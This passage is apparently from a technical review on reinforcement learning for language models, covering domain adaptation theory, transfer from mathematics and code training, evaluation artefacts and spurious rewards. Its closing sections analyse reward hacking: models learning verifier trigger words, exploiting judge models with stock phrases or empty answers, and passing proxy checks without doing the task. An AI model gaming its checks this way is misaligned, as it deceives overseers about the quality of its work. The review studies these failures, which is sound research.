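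Yang and colleagues used only rewards that check for a correct answer in their experiments, and they leave other kinds of reward to future work. If the developer applied their curriculum to the memos, it would favour mathematics problems that help memos pass the script. Once every memo passed, it would also treat the memo domain as fully learned.

### What theory says about a new domain

Theorists have tried to bound how badly a model can do in a domain where it has no labels. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier $h$ that learns from labelled examples in a source domain $S$ and then has to work in a target domain $T$. Their example is a spam filter that learns from many users' email and then has to work for a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

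$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The left side, $\varepsilon_T(h)$, is the filter's error rate on the new user's email. The developer can measure the source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, which is the filter's error rate on the original users' email.

The middle term is the distance between the domains. Any two filters in the class $\mathcal H$ under consideration disagree at some rate on the source email and at some rate on the target email. Half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of filters. Measuring it requires only unlabelled email. In practice, researchers approximate such distances by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The domains are close if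 the classifier can't tell them apart.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the best single filter for both domains. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of email as everyone else, so the distance is 0, and 30% of it is newsletters. The other users mark newsletters as spam, and the filter has learned to classify their email perfectly, so its source error is also 0. If the new user also considers newsletters spam, $\lambda$ is 0 and the filter makes no mistakes. If the new user wants to read them, any filter must misclassify each newsletter for either the new user or the others, so $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the filter is wrong on 30% of the new user's email.

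The unlabelled email and the original users' labels are identical in the two cases, so only the new user's labels can distinguish them. This is why *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) says that the term can't be estimated without target labels. Researchers usually assume that it is small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring it, partly because methods that make two domains look alike to the model can change $\lambda$. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives a bound without $\lambda$, but the term that replaces it compares the true labelling rules of the two domains, so it also depends on knowing the right answers in the target domain.

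The bound is almost useless for mathematics and legal memos. The theorem covers yes-or-no classification, but even if one extended it, the distance term would be close to its maximum of 1 for a class of models as flexible as large neural networks, because any competent classifier can tell an algebra problem from a question about a non-compete clause. The bound would then allow error rates of up to 100%. A larger class of models makes $\lambda$ smaller, since it is more likely to contain a model that is good at both tasks, but it also makes the distance larger. A useless bound doesn't imply that transfer will fail. Language models often do well on tasks that look very different from their fine-tuning data, and *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is not sufficient for analysing pretrained models.

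### Plain training against special methods

During the 2010s, researchers developed many algorithms meant to make models generalize better to new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested eight of them against plain training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average error. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They tested on each domain in turn after training on the others. After training 45,900 networks, they found that carefully tuned plain training matched or beat the best earlier results. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, plain training scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published method.

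One explanation is that the special methods give up too much accuracy on the training domains. They usually add a penalty to encourage generalization, and *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimizing the error and the penalty together can increase the error on both the training domains and new ones. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) explain the differences between methods as a trade-off between training error and model complexity, and recommend plain training with ordinary regularization.

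A model that has learned to rely on a misleading cue can do worse than chance when the cue reverses, and most general-purpose remedies don't help. In Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit usually predicts its label in two domains and the opposite label in the third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that plain training scored 21.1% on the third domain, where guessing would score about 50%. Thirteen other standard methods scored between 20% and 28%, while the paper's own method scored 59.9%.

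The developer also has to choose among the many candidate models that each training run produces, with different settings and stopping points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, because choosing with data from the hidden domain defeats the purpose of the test. The developer can choose the candidate with the best mathematics score or the highest pass rate on the script. In the toy model, choosing by pass rate would have selected the worst run.

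### Accuracy on the line

Choosing by the mathematics score would make sense if performance in one domain reliably predicted performance in another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that it often does in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each model's accuracy on its usual test with its accuracy on data from a different distribution. Some of this data came from WILDS, a benchmark based on real applications, such as classifying satellite images from later years or identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations.

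The two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation. This applies $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues derive such a line for a simple model in which two classes form round Gaussian clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

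$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% on the original test scores about 81.5% on the shifted one, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)=1.28$, $0.7\times1.28=0.90$ and $\Phi(0.90)=0.815$. One that scores 99% scores about 95%.

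The fit was extremely good for some shifts. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models for a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 98.4% for the satellite images. More data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. The line is much more precise than the Ben-David bound, which only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be.

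There are several exceptions:

- On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples in which the model has to detect tumours, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs.
- When the shift consisted of adding ordinary Gaussian noise to small images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.
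- Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models to a different line, as it did for the wildlife photographs.
- If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, the relationship can break down completely.

The last exception matters most for the developer. The theorem assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the model. But the developer trains the model against the script, so the model may learn to write memos that pass without being good. The mathematics score may then be a poor guide to legal quality, just as it was a poor guide to open-ended quality for Yin and colleagues' eight models. Later sections discuss a version of the line for a model's persona, and another that needs no labels because it uses agreement between models instead of accuracy.

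### The same task or a different one

Most of this research assumes something that the developer doesn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz classify the fields by the data available in training, and adding the developer's case to their scheme shows the difference:

| Setting | What the learner has in the target domain | Is it the same task as in the source domain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multitask learning | Correct labels | Usually not |
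| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled examples, sometimes with a few labels | Yes |
| Domain generalization | Nothing | Yes |
| Mathematics and legal memos | Tasks and a pass-or-fail check of form | No |

In domain adaptation and domain generalization, labels are scarce but the task stays the same. A model that has learned the right features for detecting tumours at one hospital can apply them directly at another. Writing a correct proof and writing a sound memo share at most some habits of reasoning, and this research has no theorem that quantifies how much those habits help. Multitask learning does cover different tasks, but it supplies an accurate signal for each, and Ben-David and colleagues note that its theoretical bounds require labels from every task. Neither line of research usually includes a weak reward that pushes the model in the wrong direction.

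A modified version of *To Mix or To Merge* could test the developer's case fairly cheaply, without paying a lawyer, because its science questions are multiple choice with known answers. Researchers could train one model on mathematics with accurate rewards and on science with a reward for choosing any of the listed options, and train an otherwise identical model without the mathematics. They could then score both models on science using the correct answers, which were withheld during training, to measure how much the accurate mathematics reward had contributed.

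## How far competence transfers from mathematics and code

Several research groups have run simpler versions of this test. They train a language model on mathematics or code, then measure its skill in other domains, where it received no reward. Their conclusions conflict. One group found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved almost everything else, while another found that the gains mostly stayed in the training domain. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting models, the tasks tested and how each group read the models' answers.

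### One set of problems, two training methods

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. Those that had improved were usually trained with reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning.

To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems in two ways. A base model has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. In one version, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. In the other, it learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model.

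| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
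| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while imitation lowered several sharply. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to on-policy training (training on text the model writes itself), regardless of whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Imitating another model's text moves the network's outputs and internal representations further from their starting point than on-policy training does. This is encouraging for the developer, whose model writes its own proofs and memos.

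The size of the transfer is less certain. Huan and colleagues summarize it with a transferability index:

$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of 79.6 for science, code, planning and medicine together. Almost nine tenths of the numerator comes from the planning test, so the index does not show that four fifths of the improvement carried over. Planning rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, compared with 37% for code, 35% for science and 7% for medicine. Every version of the model scored above 65 on planning after training, whatever the method, so the base model was probably failing to answer in a form that the grader accepted. Without planning, the average gain on these tests is 9.5 points instead of 20.8.

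The index also becomes very large when mathematics scores barely improve. A version fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning has an index of 741.5, and its average mathematics score rose by less than five points.

Instruction following hardly changed under reinforcement learning, just as in the mathematics-only training in *To Mix or To Merge*.

### Gains that stay in the training domain

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, scores rose 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell 3.2 points elsewhere. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points outside their training domains, but they don't explain the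 whole result, because 12 of the 18 got worse there and the median change was about −2.5 points.

These 18 models differ in data, algorithm and much else, so Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on code and knowledge-heavy tests combined. The gap between its mathematics results and its results on the other tests widened during training and then levelled off.

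The loss varied by subject. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and among the 18 public models, those trained only on mathematics gained more on code (4.8 points) than on mathematics (2.2). Public models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but their scores on knowledge-heavy tests fell by 0.3. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning, because mathematics and code both use fixed logical steps and exact syntax, while a legal or financial question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document.

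This matters for the developer because a legal memo is about as far from exact syntax as any of their benchmarks. Training on one knowledge-heavy subject also helped very little with others. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions got better at mathematics but worse on knowledge-heavy tests. So replacing mathematics with another subject that has known answers, such as medicine, would not necessarily make the training transfer better to law.

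### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained on mathematics and one trained on chat usually differ in both their training prompts and the kind of verifier that scored their responses. Yin and colleagues varied these two factors separately. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat. For the mathematics and mixed-subject questions, they scored responses either with a verifier that compared final answers or with a reward model that judged the whole response. The chat prompts had no reference answers, so only the reward model could score those responses.

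The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a judge model to score open-ended answers.

| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
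| Mixed questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training data made little difference to the model's scores in mathematics and code. Chat training raised the mathematics score by 7.6 points and mathematics training raised it by 8.2, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. But on AlpacaEval, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored less than half as high as the one trained on chat.

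Neither a richer reward nor broader prompts alone closed this gap. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts, probably because solutions to a competition problem differ little beyond the final answer. The same switch added 12.7 points with the mixed questions. More data with a verifier didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, a public model trained on about 46 times as many verifiable questions, scored 30.3.

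Chat training also produced higher scores than mathematics training in a model with eight billion parameters. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 63.6 after chat training and 35.6 after training on mathematics with a verifier. Chat training kept its advantage on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. It also kept its advantage on AlpacaEval when Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the scores fell to 21.9 for chat and 8.9 for mathematics.

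Transfer therefore seems easier to mathematics than from it. Hu and colleagues' knowledge-trained copy improved at mathematics, and so did the model that *To Mix or To Merge* trained only on following instructions. If, as Yang and colleagues suggested, base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, almost any reinforcement learning may bring those skills out. Yin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to raise the code score to 83.5, while the AlpacaEval score kept rising, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000. The developer's memos need transfer from mathematics and code, which seems to be the harder direction.

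### Base models have more to gain

Mathematics training alone raised the base model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. This gain may overstate the transfer to open-ended writing, because a base model's initial score is a poor measure of its skill. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will score better on nearly any test.

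Yin and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that can already follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points, from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics with their own data and recipe, and found a gain of 1.4 points outside mathematics. The two groups draw different lessons, but both found a small positive transfer on the one starting model they share.

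| Model before mathematics training | Already tuned? | Change in mathematics | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | No | +26.1 | +20.8 on other reasoning, +7.6 on non-reasoning tasks |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No | +8.2 | +24.4 on code, +25.6 on AlpacaEval |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (Yin and colleagues' recipe) | Yes | +3.2 | +1.8 on code, +2.5 on AlpacaEval |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (Hu and colleagues' recipe) | Yes | +6.5 | +1.4 on code and knowledge |
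| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | +3.1 | −1.8 on code and knowledge |

The rows use different tests, and the models differ in family and size as well as tuning, so the table can't prove that tuning is the cause. It does suggest which results are relevant to the developer. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model on good legal writing won't gain 25 points from the model learning to stop. It is more reasonable to expect a change of one or two points in either direction.

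### Better answers or better-placed answers

Benchmarks usually rely on an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the answer key. If training changes where the model writes its answer, the score can change even if the answer stays the same.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how often training on mathematics raises a model's score in other subjects only by changing the format of its answers. Models trained on mathematics learn to put the final answer in a typeset box. On one multiple-choice science question, a base model named option B in a sentence at the end of its response, while its successor, trained on mathematics, put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that looked only in boxes credited only the second model.

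Lyu tested four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Each pair consisted of a base model and its successor after reinforcement learning. The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with answer extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points when the same responses were scored with a single extractor that accepted a clearly stated answer wherever it appeared. So 82% of the reported improvement was a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead. On one of the tests, four public extractors gave changes of +30.6, +30.6, +1.0 and −1.8 points for identical outputs.

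This doesn't mean that most published transfer isn't real, because Lyu generated new outputs with his own prompts and did not reproduce the published evaluations. On a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, the format share was only 2% (confidence interval about −19% to 20%). The base model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked.

Learning the response format probably affects results in the other studies too, to different degrees. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, Yin and colleagues' model scored 7.3 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, compared with 58.5 for the base model. After five passes it scored 81.1. A model is unlikely to forget how to program and then relearn it from mathematics problems, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to learning the response format. Format may therefore also explain part of the final gain of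 24.4 points. It is less likely to explain the gain in mathematics. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of problems, and correct answers in the wrong format were rare from the start.

Measurement artefacts can also hide transfer. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a finance model's accuracy fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on the medical benchmark PubMedQA and from 6.4% to 4.8% on the legal benchmark LegalBench. PubMedQA questions ask for yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. Scores this low suggest that the answer extractor was missing most of the answers. Some of the evidence that reinforcement learning fails to transfer to law may therefore reflect formatting as much as legal reasoning.

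Other evaluation choices also affect reported scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results, and Lyu notes that most of those papers reported lower base-model accuracies than the official ones, which makes any later improvement look bigger. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested well-known models under uniform conditions. One scored 30.9% on a 30-problem competition test, compared with a reported 46.7%, although several others scored slightly higher than reported.

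Tu and colleagues also show that a model can raise its score by leaving fewer questions unanswered. On factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning-trained counterpart left 103. On the questions both attempted, the reasoning-trained model was less accurate, at 10.0% compared with 12.5%. A lawyer grading the developer's memos would need to distinguish better legal knowledge from more frequent guessing.

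### When random rewards work too

Even if a careful lawyer confirms that the legal memos have improved, the accurate mathematics reward may not be the cause, because Qwen-Math models have also improved with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

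In the simple form of the GRPO update given earlier, a random reward should do nothing on average. The advantage $A_i$ is then independent of what the model wrote, so the expected contribution of a response is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=0$$

Any improvement must come from something this equation leaves out, such as the limit on how far one update can move the probabilities, or from random steps that happen to add up in a useful direction.

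Shao and colleagues favour the explanation that the limit, known as clipping, amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and training with random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. The same training often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which lack a habit that helps as much.

Others suspect that the gains from random rewards reflect memorization. Gupta and Joshi report in their review that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. They also report that the gains largely vanished on a competition held in 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the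 contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, sharply lowers the Qwen base models' accuracy, so training may partly restore performance that the template had suppressed.

Newer experiments make it hard to attribute the whole effect to memorization or to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, and OLMo-2, whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. They compared a snapshot from the end of general pretraining with one taken slightly later, after the model had begun training on a curated mix of higher-quality data. They trained both snapshots on the same responses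 with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses.

| Who wrote the responses | Average gain, earlier snapshot | Average gain, later snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier snapshot | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later snapshot | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later snapshot gained more from identical training, so the difference came from the model. Results also depended heavily on luck. The best run raised the later snapshot from 13.5% to 80.0%, though the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

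Given these results, if a model trained with the mathematics reward writes better memos than its twin, there are two possible explanations. It may have learned to reason more carefully, or reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts might have brought out skills it already had, whatever the reward. Training a third model on the same problems with random rewards could help distinguish these explanations. The developer would need to train each model several times, because results vary so much between runs.

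### What lets a weak signal teach something general

If training mainly brings out existing skills, a model's earlier training should predict how much it learns from weak supervision. Rahman and colleagues tested this with three kinds of weak supervision: very few problems, wrong reference answers, and rewards based on the model's own confidence or on a majority vote among its answers. The training curves may help explain why their Qwen model learned more than their Llama model from eight mathematics problems.

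Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum:

$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{\,t:\bar r_t\ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\,\}$$

When trained on eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B after 170, and a version of Qwen with extra mathematical pretraining after 302. The two slower models improved more on new problems, including science problems. Llama apparently got its reward sooner by memorizing the answers.

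Results from training with wrong answers support the same conclusion. The researchers replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most common mistake. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama got worse once half were wrong, although its training reward in mathematics rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many answers were wrong.

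The models also differed in how well their reasoning supported their answers. A judge model checked whether the steps in each solution justified the conclusion, which Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithfulness. In mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, but the variety was mostly among unfaithful solutions and did not help Llama generalize.

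The contrast depends on how well pretraining matches the domain and has little to do with the model family. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also deteriorated when half the answers were wrong. To test the cause, Rahman and colleagues prepared a Llama base model in different ways before reinforcement learning. They gave some versions 52 billion extra tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or final solutions only. When reinforcement learning used eight problems or majority-vote rewards, only the versions fine-tuned on full reasoning improved substantially. Extra pretraining strengthened the effect, and combining the two worked best under all three kinds of weak supervision.

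Qwen's tolerance for bad rewards on MATH-500 may come partly from memorization. Tu and colleagues found that, given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could correctly answer 58% of MATH-500 problems but none from a new competition. The gains on science problems and the experiment with Llama are harder to dismiss.

The memo script checks format, unlike these weak signals, but its reward would also saturate early, and if the same pattern holds, the model would learn little of general use from it. It looks more promising to train the model before reinforcement learning on legal texts and on worked examples in which each conclusion follows from the cited authority. Rahman and colleagues tried this only in mathematics, so its value for law is a conjecture, but the lawyer could check whether the model's citations support its conclusions before reinforcement learning begins.

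### Evidence from research work

Frontier models, which are much larger than those in the controlled studies, offer a rougher test of transfer. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their competence is evidently not confined to work that a program can check.

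But METR's result can't show that the improvement came from accurate rewards in mathematics and code. Frontier developers also pay professionals for examples and judgements in many other fields, enlarge their models, and improve the pretraining data. All of these could help with hard-to-score tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a sharper division between engineering and judgement. They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but those researchers rejected both results. This fits the controlled studies, in which gains transferred to code far more reliably than to tasks that call for judgement. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail this way, and the agents dated from July 2026 or earlier, at least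 one METR doubling period ago.

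## How cheap checkers are gamed

Even if some skills carry over from mathematics, the developer's model keeps training on the memo script, which rewards many bad memos. The damage from these false positives depends partly on how common they are, but more on whether the model can learn to produce them.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Two rates describe the errors of a pass-or-fail verifier. The false positive rate, $\rho^+$, is the probability that it rewards a bad output. The false negative rate, $\rho^-$, is the probability that it rejects a good one. A good output therefore earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

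$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Because GRPO compares each response with its group's average, this difference determines how much the model can learn. Suppose half the memos in a large group are good, and the verifier has $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.2$. Good memos receive 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the group's mean is 0.45. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.35 for good memos and −0.35 for bad ones, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect verifier. The signal is 70% as strong, which matches $J=0.7$.

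If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing from the verifier, and if $J$ is negative, training on the verifier makes the model worse. The script in the earlier toy model passed 95% of sloppy memos and failed 20% of careful ones. So $J=1-0.95-0.20=-0.15$, which is the rate at which the log-odds of careful work fell.

Training can tolerate many random errors. In their review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that $J$ was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But $J$ doesn't fully predict the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the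 same $J$. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments with $J=0.3$, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a verifier is correct except that it also accepts any wrong answer containing a certain word. At first the model uses the word in 1% of its answers and gets 20% of its answers right. The false positive rate is about 1%, so $J$ is about 0.99, and the calculation for random errors predicts almost perfect learning.

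Answers with the word earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average. If accuracy stays the same, replicator dynamics raise the log-odds of using the word by 0.8 per unit of time. The word's share grows from 1% to 50% in about six units and to 99% in under twelve. By then right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so nothing in the training maintains accuracy.

Egashira and colleagues tested errors of this kind on arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy loss followed the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, which is how far answers containing the trigger scored above average. In the example, the product is about 0.01 × 0.79, or 0.008. A model that never produces the trigger can't learn to exploit it, however large the reward.

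One trigger word reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because that trigger's conditional advantage was too low.

Models also find triggers that nobody planted. In one experiment in the review, a judge model was vulnerable to stock phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as one such phrase with no answer. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing.

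Some systematic errors are much less dangerous because the model can't learn to exploit them. One team trained a model on short programs graded by incomplete tests. The tests inflated its training reward by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

The memo script, by contrast, is unusually easy to exploit, because its triggers are the headings, length and citations that it asks for.

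### Error rates by type of checker

Whether a checker errs by accepting or rejecting depends on what it tests and who built it. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements for the main types.

Answer matchers, which compare a final answer with a reference, err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers, often because the answer has an unexpected form. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

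Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, err mostly by accepting incorrect programs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests written by a language model can instead reject correct repairs, as 61.9% of them did in one audit.

Scripts that check a proxy property are the closest match to the developer's checks. In one logic benchmark, the model is supposed to infer a general rule, but the checker tests only whether it labels the given examples correctly. One model trained with RLVR listed the labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Even proof checkers can have this weakness. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses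 the intended problem.

Judge models usually accept too much, though some reward models do the opposite:

| Verifier for mathematics | $\rho^+$ | $\rho^-$ | $J$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based answer matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The last two have similar values of $J$, but the judge gives the model many more false positives to exploit. This comparison is rough because the reward model's figures come from different problems. Responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less than their number suggests. Nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

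Nearly all these rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs, but a model's outputs keep changing during training. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a judge without reference answers had a false positive rate of 32% on responses from weak models and 83% on responses from strong ones. A judge's error rate measured before training may therefore be far lower than its error rate later in training.

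### Hacking the judge

Rubric grading can fail because the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these problems. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to apply the rubrics in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three frontier models graded the same responses with the same rubrics but never supplied rewards. On the original model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

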